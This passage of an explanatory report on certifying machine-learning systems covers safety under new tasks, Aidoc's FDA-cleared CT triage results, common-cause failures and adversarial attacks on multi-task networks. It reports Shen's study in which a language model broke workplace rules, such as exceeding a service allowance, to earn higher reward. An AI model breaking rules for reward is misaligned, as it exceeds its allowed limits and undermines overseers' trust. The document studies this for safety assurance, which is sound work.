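Double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how nearly the extremes of A, B and R occur in the same direction. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.05, a small change in the task can alter the safe controller at least 3.3 times as much as the ordinary one. For ‖A‖ = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller can change more than the ordinary one. The proof doesn't apply in this example once ‖A‖ reaches about 0.26.

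Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In their simulations, the safe rule's estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently larger, even when the theorem's conditions failed. They also tested whether the difference affects learning, by training agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The error is the distance between what the agent does and what its teacher would do:

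| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, limited data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids marked regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-records agent was a language model with one billion parameters. It learned from a larger model, GPT-5.2, prompted either with or without safety requirements, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. On training tasks, the agent copied GPT-5.2 about equally well with either prompt, but on new tasks it copied the version with the safety requirements much less well.

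The errors aren't accident rates, because an agent can act differently from a safe teacher and still be safe. The language model was also very small by current standards. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat competence on a new task as evidence of safety on it. Slutzky and colleagues warn that safe behaviour in new runs of a familiar task doesn't imply safe behaviour on an unfamiliar one.

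### Safety that partly carried over

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used rewards instead of imitation to train a language model with four billion parameters in simulated workplaces. The model could finish each job within the stated rules, but it could earn a higher reward by breaking them, for example by exceeding its allowance for a paid service. One version of the model learned from the task reward alone, while another also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule.

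Shen trained both versions on work with limited resources, then tested them on releasing a finished product. In the release tasks, the rules for evidence and approval changed during the job, so an earlier test report or approval could become invalid. In another experiment, Shen trained the model only on repairing and validating software and tested it on allocating resources.

| New tasks | Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
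|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with changing evidence rules | Finished within the rules | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same, with changing permissions for an outside vendor | Finished within the rules | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Resource allocation, after training on software validation | Broke a rule for a higher reward than any permitted method could earn | 32% | 45% | 27% |
| Resource allocation, after training on software validation | Broke any rule | 63% | 74% | 63% |

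On the first set of release tasks, the model trained with the penalty completed 89% of tasks safely, compared with 53% for the model trained on the task reward alone and 67% for the model before training. The gain was smaller when vendor permissions also changed. In the resource-allocation test, the penalty-trained model committed fewer of the most profitable violations, but it broke at least one rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model.

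The same version had broken no rules in 48 attempts at the software task it was trained on. A certifier who saw only that test might have expected the model to behave well on resource allocation, where it broke a rule more than half the time.

Changing the description of a task also greatly changed how often the model followed the rules. Shen presented the same changing-evidence problems as warehouse work and as public services, with different tool names but the same calculations and checks. The version trained with the penalty finished 88% of the warehouse jobs within the rules but only 46% of the public-service jobs. It completed the work every time, so a test of output quality would have missed the difference.

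Shen used one trained model for each version compared, so another training run might give different figures. The experiments still show that safety training can help on tasks the model never saw. This doesn't contradict Slutzky and colleagues, who studied imitation and note that learning through direct interaction could work differently. The benefit ranged from large to none, so the certifier still has to test each critical task.

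### The objection from unbounded use

Nobody can list everything people will ask of a language model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general models have too many applications, each with its own risks, for their safety to be evaluated as a whole. Safety engineers assess a system against an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Without one, they cannot decide which hazards matter or which test cases are representative.

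In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and a co-author extend the argument to benchmarks. They object to using an arbitrary set of tasks as a sign of a model's general capabilities and risks, and hold that evidence for a safety-critical or defence system has to address the requirements of its application. The statistics of the earlier certificate support their objection, because benchmark tasks are usually not a random sample from any defined collection, so a high score doesn't bound the share of other tasks on which the model will do well.

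General models are already entering safety-critical work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, mention conversational assistants in clinics and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They find that developing such models can be too complex for established assurance methods to work.

One reply is to certify a defined use of the model instead of the model itself. Khlaaf supports this approach in the reissued *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to military agents. Testers would define a bounded mission, then sample situations from it, and claim coverage only of that mission.

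For example, a hospital might use a language model to answer pharmacists' questions about adult doses of the drugs on a fixed list. The inputs are identifiable and an expert can check the answers, so 2,995 randomly sampled questions with no wrong answers would support a limit of 0.1% on the error rate. Poor performance on an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not affect this certificate. Extending it to children's doses would require new tests.

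The hospital also has to filter out questions that fall outside the defined use. If 2% of questions fall outside it and the filter catches 95% of those, one question in a thousand gets an answer that no certificate covers. If all those answers are wrong, they alone reach an error limit of 0.1%, so the filter needs its own requirement and test. Testers who deliberately choose varied situations may find more kinds of failure, but the binomial formula doesn't apply to their results.

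CFG's think-tank report *We have no Science of safe AI* finds traditional safety standards inadequate because a general-purpose model can work in many high-stakes settings at once. It recommends basing standards on the model's capabilities instead of its specific uses.

The two approaches partly address different dangers. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call safety in a particular context of use "downstream" and use "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A certificate for dose questions is a downstream claim. It can show that pharmacists get correct answers, but someone who obtains the same model without the hospital's filter can still ask it how to make a bomb.

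## Eleven findings, one model: a medical device cleared in 2026

A defined use can contain many tasks. On January 7, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software that checks CT scans of the body for eleven findings. Aidoc, a company based in Tel Aviv, makes the software. The FDA published the clearance letter with Aidoc's summary of the evidence, which gives a separate result for each finding (FDA, 2026).

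### What the software does and what clearance means

The hospital's system sends each scan to a cloud server, where the software checks it for the eleven findings. If the software detects a possible finding, it sends the radiologist a notification with a small grey preview labelled as unsuitable for diagnosis. This process, called triage, helps the radiologist decide which scans to open sooner, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis from the full images.

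The software never takes a scan off the reading list or moves it down. If it misses a finding, the patient keeps their ordinary place in the queue. But a radiologist who reads flagged scans first gets to the others later, so false flags make other patients wait longer.

Aidoc fine-tuned the software from a locked foundation model, a large network trained beforehand as a starting point for many tasks. The fine-tuned software is also locked, so it does not keep learning in use. The summary omits how many parameters the eleven findings share and whether each has its own head.

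Clearance means that FDA found the software "substantially equivalent" to a device legally on the market. Aidoc compared the new software with its earlier product for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The earlier product looks for one finding and the new one for eleven, but Aidoc argues in the summary that both have the same purpose and a similar design, and that each new finding is urgent in its own right. Like a comparison with a single-task baseline, equivalence doesn't by itself limit any miss rate, and the limits came from the performance goals of Aidoc's study.

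### The study and its eleven results

Aidoc ran the study on existing scans from six US sites. It assessed each finding separately on 280 scans, about half of which showed that finding. Three senior radiologists determined the right answers. The test scans came from a different period or a different hospital than the training scans.

The summary reports three measures for each finding. Sensitivity is how often the software flags a scan that has the finding, and specificity is how often it leaves a scan without the finding unflagged. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the software scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it. The goals were an AUC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity each above 80%.

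The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the counts of errors follow from the percentages.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Missed | Specificity | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 0.999 (0.997–1) | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 2 of 146 | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) | 2 of 134 |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 (0.985–0.997) | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 7 of 139 | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) | 6 of 141 |
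| Appendicitis | 0.995 (0.986–1) | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 3 of 141 | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) | 3 of 139 |
| Bowel starved of blood, or gas in its wall | 0.988 (0.975–0.997) | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 5 of 146 | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) | 5 of 134 |
| Obstructive renal stone | 0.986 (0.973–0.995) | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 9 of 150 | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) | 4 of 130 |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 (0.952–0.991) | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 7 of 154 | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) | 5 of 126 |
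| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 (0.991–1) | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 3 of 145 | 99.3% (95.9–100) | 1 of 135 |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 (0.999–1) | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 1 of 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 2 of 140 |
| Liver injury | 0.999 (0.997–1) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 2 of 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 2 of 140 |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 (0.995–1) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 2 of 140 | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 1 of 140 |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 (0.976–0.998) | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 5 of 143 | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) | 5 of 137 |

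Every finding met every goal. Because all of them had to pass, the claim that all eleven sensitivities exceed 80% needs no correction for multiple tests. The evidence for it is very strong. If the software really missed 20% of renal stones, the chance of nine or fewer misses in 150 scans would be about one in a million.

But a limit of 20% is loose, and samples of this size can't support a very strict one. Even if the software had found all 140 spleen injuries, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence only that it misses at most 2.1% of such injuries. The interval for renal stones includes a miss rate of 11.1%.

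### The mean and the individual findings

Aidoc's announcement gives a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98%. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution* repeats both means but gives no figures for individual findings. Both means are correct, but the software missed 9 of 150 renal stones and only 1 of 140 spleen injuries, so its observed miss rate was about eight times as high for stones. The mean sensitivity would still be 97% if the software missed 33% of cases for one finding and none for the other ten, and that miss rate would fail the study's goal.

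The spread among the findings may be partly due to chance. If all eleven had the same true miss rate of about 2.9%, and the eleven sets of scans were independent, the results would vary at least this much about one time in nine. The study therefore doesn't show that the software is worse at stones than at the other findings. A hospital worried about stones should still plan for the upper limit on the miss rate from the stone scans alone.

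Each result is also an average over patients. Of the kidney-injury scans for which the summary records the patient's sex, 100 came from men and 36 from women. The software missed two kidney injuries in all. The summary doesn't report sensitivity for women separately, but if both missed injuries were in women, the software missed 5.6% of the women with kidney injuries.

### False flags on a scan with none of the findings

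Radiologists will also want to know how often the model flags a scan that has none of the eleven findings. This rate can't be calculated from the eleven specificities alone, because it also depends on how often the false flags fall on the same scans.

For each finding, the false-flag rate is one minus the specificity. The chance of at least one false flag lies between the highest of the eleven rates, 4.3% for abscesses, and their sum, 26.6%. If the errors are independent, it is one minus the product of the specificities:

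1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × … × 0.964) ≈ 24%

At the low end, every false flag falls on scans that also have a false flag for an abscess. At the high end, no scan gets more than one false flag. In both cases, 100 such scans produce about 27 false flags on average. These might interrupt the radiologist four times at the low end, for scans with about six flags each, or about 27 times at the high end, for scans with one flag each.

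The calculation assumes that the study's negative scans are typical of scans with no finding at all, but many may not be. A negative scan for appendicitis only has to lack appendicitis, and the summary lists cancer, injuries and inflammatory disease among the conditions present in negative scans. A scan with none of these might produce fewer false flags. The calculation also assumes that all eleven checks run on the scan, which may not be true if the scan leaves out the pelvis, for example. The eleven rates are also based on only 36 false flags in total.

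Aidoc could replace the range with a direct estimate by having radiologists label the same scans for all eleven findings, then counting the clean scans with at least one flag. The study may not have produced those labels. Its eleven sets of 280 scans total 3,080 counting repeats, but only 1,769 scans were distinct, so Aidoc used some scans for more than one finding but not every scan for all eleven.

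The same gap affects patients with several findings, although having more than one can help. Someone hurt in a car crash may have injuries to both the spleen and the liver, and a flag for either one gets the scan read early. At the study's miss rates, the software has at most a 0.7% chance of missing both, and a 0.01% chance if the errors are independent.

### Other settings

For each finding, hospitals can choose from four other settings that trade sensitivity against specificity. The table compares the default with the two extremes, using the summary's results for each finding.

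| Setting | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity | Chance of a false flag on a scan with no findings | The same, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 12.8%–79.0% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 4.3%–26.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 1.4%–3.6% | 3.6% |

Aidoc's announcement also cites a sensitivity of "up to 98.5%" and a specificity of "up to 99.7%", which appear to come from these averages. The two figures match the means at opposite extreme settings, so a hospital can't get both at once. The most sensitive setting also doesn't reduce misses for every finding. For small bowel obstruction, it missed eight scans, one more than the default.

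The announcement also claims roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best software for single findings, but doesn't show how this was calculated. At the default setting, the average false-flag rate per finding is 2.4%. Software with ten times that rate would have a specificity of about 76%, too low to meet the goal in Aidoc's study. Aidoc may have compared something else, such as alerts in daily use.

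### What rare findings do to the value of a flag

In the study, 141 of the software's renal stone flags were correct and 4 were false, but more than half of the scans showed a stone. In a hospital where few scans do, a larger share of the flags would be false, because the software would check many more scans without a stone for each one with a stone.

If a share p of scans show the finding, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct is

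sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

This share is called the positive predictive value. The summary states that Aidoc assessed it but gives no values. The table applies the formula to three findings, using both the study's frequencies and invented ones.

| Finding | Correct flags in the study | If 10% of scans show it | If 1% show it | If 0.1% show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 98.6% | 88.5% | 41.2% | 6.5% |
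| Obstructive renal stone | 97.2% | 77.2% | 23.6% | 3.0% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 95.7% | 71.3% | 18.4% | 2.2% |

A low value doesn't necessarily make the flag useless. If one scan in a hundred shows a renal stone, about one flagged scan in four does. For an urgent condition, that may be well worth interrupting a radiologist. However, if most flags for a rare finding are false, radiologists may start to ignore them, and the study did not measure what radiologists do with the flags.

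The half-positive test sets were sensible for measuring sensitivity. If only 1% of scans show a finding, collecting 140 examples from a random sample would take about 14,000 scans. But a hospital then has to know how common each finding is among its own patients to work out how many flags will be correct. It also has to assume that the positive scans in the test set resemble those of its own patients, because a set with many large, obvious stones would overstate how well the software detects small ones.

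### Four more findings in March

On March 26, 2026, the FDA cleared Aidoc's software for four more findings. Aidoc again used 280 scans per finding, this time from a total of 772 distinct scans, and compared the software with the same aortic dissection product.

| Finding | Sensitivity | Missed | Specificity | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | 94.8% (89.5–97.9) | 7 of 134 | 95.9% (91.3–98.5) | 6 of 146 |
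| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) | 5 of 138 | 96.5% (92.0–98.8) | 5 of 142 |
| Large aortic aneurysm | 97.1% (92.7–99.2) | 4 of 138 | 97.2% (92.9–99.2) | 4 of 142 |
| Shoulder fracture or dislocation | 97.8% (93.7–99.5) | 3 of 136 | 99.3% (96.2–100) | 1 of 144 |

The results are similar to January's, but the AUC goal is worded more strictly. The January summary required an AUC above 0.95, whereas in March the lower end of the AUC's confidence interval had to be above 0.95. All eleven January findings would also have met the March goal, though small bowel obstruction, with a lower end of 0.952, only narrowly.

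If a hospital runs all fifteen checks on a scan with none of the findings, the chance of at least one false flag is between 4.3% and 37.8%. If errors are independent, that chance rises from 24% with the eleven earlier checks to 32% with all fifteen. Each clearance can therefore meet its own goals while the total number of false flags grows, and neither summary includes a goal for that total. The March summary also reports no new results for the eleven earlier findings, which would matter if Aidoc had changed any parameters used to detect them.

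### Whether every finding needs its own clearance

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, another maker of radiology software, asked FDA to drop the requirement for a new clearance in many such cases. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) sets out the request. A company with one clearance for triage software could sell further triage software without another clearance, and a similar rule would apply to software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. The company would have to monitor performance after release, publish more information and train users. All existing rules for these device types would still apply, but FDA would no longer check the evidence before sale. Aidoc already had a triage clearance, so it could probably have added its fifteen findings this way.

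Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that current evidence requirements don't suit software that looks for more than a hundred findings at once. Patients wait longer for tools that hospitals in other countries already use, and some companies shrink their products in response to FDA's feedback, a change nobody systematically tracks. At Aidoc's rate of 280 scans per finding, testing a hundred findings would require a panel of radiologists to decide the right answer 28,000 times. But a company that tested just as carefully under the exemption would still need the radiologists to do that work, and would save only the cost and delay of FDA's review.

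The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption in its comments (RSNA, 2026), arguing that each new use can fail in its own ways, that only dedicated tests can find these failures, and that one successful product doesn't guarantee the next. It also warns that failures may go unnoticed. A radiologist who opens a falsely flagged scan can see the mistake, but a scan the device misses stays in the normal queue with nothing to mark the error. A hospital could still find the misses by comparing the flags with the final reports, since radiologists eventually read every scan. That makes monitoring after release more practical for triage than for many other uses, but it finds a fault only after patients have waited.

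The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) took a middle position and listed conditions in case FDA granted the exemption, including participation in an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. The college noted that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for checking such software themselves. It also warned that exempt devices would no longer have public summaries of the evidence. Without Aidoc's summary, outsiders would have known about the mean of 97% but not the nine missed renal stones.

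FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency concluded that much of the work behind one finding, such as collecting representative scans and establishing the right answers, may not carry over to another. FDA also reported that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

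FDA cites the holds as evidence that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests, while Harrison.ai takes them as a sign that the demands need another look. The figure alone isn't enough to decide between these readings. That would take a record of how many holds uncovered a fault that could have harmed patients, and how many added paperwork without changing the product.

Aidoc's results may support Harrison.ai less than they seem to. Fifteen findings built on a foundation model all reached a sensitivity of at least 94%, but the public record contains only findings that FDA cleared. If Aidoc tried others that did badly and left them out, as Harrison.ai believes companies do, the fifteen results overstate how well the next finding would do.

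FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, which let them make updates that the agency has approved in advance. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists no such plan for Aidoc's January clearance. Harrison.ai replied that these plans leave the evidence requirements unchanged. It now wants FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of studies of radiologists' performance with it. It also wants FDA to give more weight to data from other countries. Aidoc's study already tested the software alone, so the first change would mainly affect tools for detection and diagnosis.

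In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments by October 19 on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). One idea in the paper is to assess the software's competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Aidoc is developing software that drafts radiology reports. A draft could mention almost any finding, so a fixed list of eleven tests would no longer cover everything the software might get wrong.

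## When one fault makes several tasks fail together

Overlap between errors affected how many clean scans Aidoc's software would flag. Such overlap is more dangerous when a system relies on one task to compensate for another's failure.

Suppose the driving network gets a fourth head, which marks the road that is free to drive on. The car brakes for a person if the pedestrian head finds them or the free-road head marks the spot as occupied. Each head has a certificate for at most one failure in 1,000 cases with a person in the road. If the heads fail independently, both fail in at most 0.001 × 0.001 of the cases, or one in a million. But if they always fail on the same cases, both can fail in up to one case in 1,000, and both certificates are still true.

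From the two certificates alone, the developer can claim only that the joint failure rate is at most one in 1,000, which is the same bound the pedestrian head had without a backup.

### The beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one shared fault makes several functions fail. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand adds that the failures must happen within a specified time. For a car, that might be one image or one second.

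The usual way to quantify such failures is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. If each of two tasks fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

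The first term is the chance of a common cause, which makes both tasks fail. The second is the chance that two unrelated failures coincide. With p = 0.001:

| Share of failures from common causes | How often both tasks fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | one in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | one in 91,000 |
| 10% | one in 9,900 |
| 50% | one in 2,000 |
| 100% | one in 1,000 |

When common causes account for 10% of each task's failures, they produce nearly all the joint failures, so improving the heads separately hardly reduces the joint failure rate. If the developer removed every independent failure from both heads, each task's failure rate would fall by 90%, to one in 10,000, but the joint failure rate would fall by less than 1%.

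β is hard to estimate. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails, but very little about how many fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes methods that build β from qualitative features of a system, which reliability engineers weight. Such judgements about nuclear control equipment give no obvious value of β for two heads on one backbone.

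With more than two tasks, the β for each pair doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three tasks each fail once in 1,000 cases, and each pair has a β of 10%. If one cause affects all three tasks, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases. If a different cause affects each pair, all three fail together only about once in 3.7 million cases.

### How a backbone fault reaches the heads

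A common-cause failure needs a fault and a coupling factor (something that carries the fault to several components). In a multi-task network, the backbone is a coupling factor, and at least three kinds of fault can pass through it.

A damaged weight is the easiest of these faults to trace. In the toy runway network, the distance output is h₁ + h₂ and the heading output is h₁ − h₂. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.1, h₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is 0.4, so the outputs are 1.0 and 0.2. If a memory fault holds h₁ at zero, the outputs become 0.4 and −0.4, which are both wrong even though neither head has a fault.

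An unfamiliar input can also make several tasks fail together. For example, the shared layers may map a rider on an electric scooter to a representation unlike any in training, which none of the task heads has learned to handle.

A feature missing from the backbone's representation is harder to fix by retraining a head. If the backbone produces the same representation for an empty street and for a street with someone half hidden behind a van, each head must give the same answer for both images, however it is retrained.

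Still, a fault that reaches every head doesn't necessarily make every head fail. If a fault adds 0.1 to both h₁ and h₂, the distance output rises by 0.2 but the heading output stays the same. So β can be below 100% even when tasks share a backbone. It can also be above zero when they use separate networks, since those networks may share a camera, training images and labelling mistakes.

### Counting joint failures

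The developer can measure the dependence by labelling the same test cases for both tasks and counting how often both heads fail. Take 100,000 cases with a person in the road:

| | Free-road head right | Free-road head wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian head right | 99,810 | 90 |
| Pedestrian head wrong | 90 | 10 |

Each head fails 100 times. If the heads failed independently, we would expect about 0.1 joint failures in a test this size, but there are 10, which suggests a β of about 10%.

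To certify the joint failure rate, the developer can count "both heads wrong" as one kind of failure and apply the binomial bound to it, without needing β. Ten joint failures in 100,000 cases give a 95% upper limit of about 17 in 100,000. Certifying a joint rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without a joint failure, and certifying one in a million takes about three million. The 2,995 cases used for each head's own certificate are far too few, even if every case has labels for both tasks.

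Joint failures can also be common when no single fault causes them. Suppose 1% of cases occur at night in heavy rain, where each head misses 10% of people, and neither head misses anyone in other conditions. Each head then misses one person in 1,000. Even if the heads err independently in the rain, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 10,000, which is about the same as with a β of 10%. Avoiding such conditions would lower this rate, but giving each head its own backbone wouldn't unless the new backbones were better in the rain.

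### Early experiments with attacked networks

Adversarial attacks give some evidence of how far a disturbance spreads between tasks. In such an attack, someone changes an image slightly so that the network makes an error, while a person sees little or no difference. The attacker chooses these changes to cause errors, so the results don't show how often ordinary rain or a memory fault would make several tasks fail together.

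The first results were encouraging. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that an attack on several tasks at once is hard because the changes that hurt one task partly cancel those that hurt another. If the gradients of M tasks with respect to the image are equally large on average and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their formula makes the network's vulnerability proportional to

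√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

For four unrelated tasks, the formula gives half the vulnerability of a single task. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives 79% of that vulnerability, and with perfect correlation there is no reduction. The formula applies to the average loss over the tasks, so one task can still do badly.

Mao and colleagues also trained 110 two-task networks on indoor scenes, pairing each of 11 main tasks with ten partner tasks, and attacked only the main task. In 90 of the 110, the main task did better under attack than in a single-task network, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10.23%. The effect depended heavily on the partner task. One kind of depth estimation did 59% better under attack when trained with object labelling, while another did 17% worse when trained with a shading task.

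Even when a second task helped, it sometimes gave little protection. On street scenes, a strong attack cut a single-task network's object-labelling score from 48.6 to 10.2. The score of a network that also reconstructed images fell from 49.6 to 11.2, so both networks lost about 38 points.

Mao and colleagues suggest that if an attack hits one of two tasks in a car, the car can still rely on the other to prevent accidents. Their results give each task's average performance under attack, but that claim depends on how often both tasks fail on the same image.

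In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested the idea on 935 multi-task models drawn from the same 11 tasks. Extra tasks helped against attacks limited in total size, but not reliably against attacks limited at each pixel. With larger backbones, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts. For example, an attack increased object-labelling errors by 82% when that task was trained alone, and by 86% to 97% when it was trained with one of four partner tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how vulnerable the added tasks are, rather than how many there are.

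The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different settings. The 110-network experiment allowed each pixel to change by four brightness levels out of 255 and gave the second task a small weight. Ghamizi and colleagues mostly allowed eight levels and began with equal weights. When they adjusted the task weights, the networks resisted a standard attack much better, but stronger attacks that adapted to the network removed the benefit.

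A third study varied the amount of sharing, which makes it more relevant to common causes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on three indoor tasks with six levels of sharing, from no common layers to a fully shared backbone. They attacked one task and divided the average performance loss on the other two by the loss on the target:

| Target of the attack | Spill-over with nothing shared | Spill-over with the whole backbone shared |
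|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Estimating distance | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Judging which way surfaces face | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Sharing increased the spill-over for every target, though by very different amounts. Damage can also spread between networks that share no parameters (0.17 in the last row).

Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack that balances its effect across all the tasks. It did the most overall damage in seven of eight models on one data set and six of eight on another. Training on attacked images made the networks much more resistant. For one set of attacks, the average performance loss was 47% to 106% before this training and 6% to 29% after.

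### Attacks on the representation

More recent work distinguishes attacks on one task from attacks on the shared representation. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) put simple heads for classification and segmentation on one pretrained backbone. Attacks on one task transferred poorly to the other. In three of six example images, an attack on segmentation left the classification unchanged. Attacks on the shared representation significantly degraded several tasks. Six images are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern suggests that a safety case should include separate tests for faults in the backbone and faults that appear in one output.

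In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six object detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 driving images. Each network had its own parameters, but some had the same type of backbone. An attack on one detector cut the score of a segmentation network with the same backbone type from 19.8 to 1.5. The attack did less damage to a segmentation network with a different backbone type, but still cut its score by more than half, from 21.0 to 9.4.

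### Disagreement as a warning

Dependence between tasks can also help reveal errors, because the tasks' correct answers are related. A person in the road should have a box, an outline and a plausible distance, so if these outputs don't fit together, at least one is wrong.

Chen and colleagues turned this into an attack detector. It matches one network's boxes to the other's outlines when they have the same label and roughly the same position, calculates the share of each network's objects that were matched, and combines the two shares into a consistency score. For the best pairs of networks, a random attacked image had a 99.9% chance of scoring lower than a random clean one. Surprisingly, these pairs had similar backbones. The attack damaged the two networks in different ways, so their outputs disagreed more. When the attack was also designed to make the outputs agree, the chance was still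 95%.

These numbers concern attacks that disrupt much of an image. The score can be perfect even when both tasks miss the same person, which is the failure that matters most to a pedestrian. Suppose five people are in view. If the segmentation network outlines all five and the detector finds four, the matched shares are 80% and 100%, and the score is 0.89. If the segmentation network also misses the fifth person, the score rises to 1.0.

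Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *See Yourself in Others*, used other tasks to predict ordinary errors on street scenes. Separate networks labelled objects, estimated distance and judged which way surfaces face. A further network looked at the image and all three outputs, then decided for each pixel how much weight to give each task's uncertainty. The correlation between the predicted and actual errors rose as they added tasks:

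| Information used | Errors in labelling objects | Errors in distance |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own output and uncertainty | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| Labelling and distance | 0.609 | 0.489 |
| Labelling, distance and surface direction | 0.649 | 0.646 |

At the setting that caught 95% of wrongly labelled pixels, the share of correct pixels falsely flagged fell from 57% to 28%, a large improvement that still leaves many false alarms. Results were mixed on night images, which were unlike the training set. When Sun and colleagues applied their method, the correlation for one measure of uncertainty fell from 0.578 to 0.544, although another score for finding errors improved. Their tasks also ran on separate networks, so heads that share one backbone might gain less from each other.

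### A monitor on the same backbone

A safety monitor checks another function and triggers a safe response when it detects a failure. Adding the monitor as another head takes little extra computing, because the backbone has already done most of it, but the monitor then can't detect a person whom the backbone has left out of the representation. It can still catch mistakes in the pedestrian head, and may flag the representation of an unfamiliar scene as unusual.

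Suppose the pedestrian head misses 1,000 of every million people, 600 because of errors in the head and 400 because of errors in the backbone. The monitor catches 99% of the first group and none of the second. The car still misses 406 people, or about one in 2,500. The monitor is worth having, since it prevents more than half of the misses. But a developer who tests it only by tampering with the head's output would see it catch 99% of failures and expect ten missed people instead of 406.

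The monitor therefore has to pass its test on real failures of the function it watches. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them, it must catch all of 299 such failures. If the pedestrian head fails once in 1,000 cases, collecting that many failures takes about 299,000 pedestrian cases. A monitor with its own backbone needs just as many, but it is more likely to pass.

How long a failure lasts matters too. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models accidents as resulting from a road hazard that coincides with a failure of perception or of the driving policy. In one of its settings, a car driving fast between intersections overlooks a hazard for 0.8 seconds on average before detecting it late or having an accident. A monitor that compares successive images may catch a brief lapse. But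 if the backbone lacks the feature needed to detect a person, the next image may fail in the same way, so the monitor may miss the failure. Popov and colleagues add that no safety concept, including monitors, guarantees that accidents won't happen.

### Separate encoders for automotive transformers

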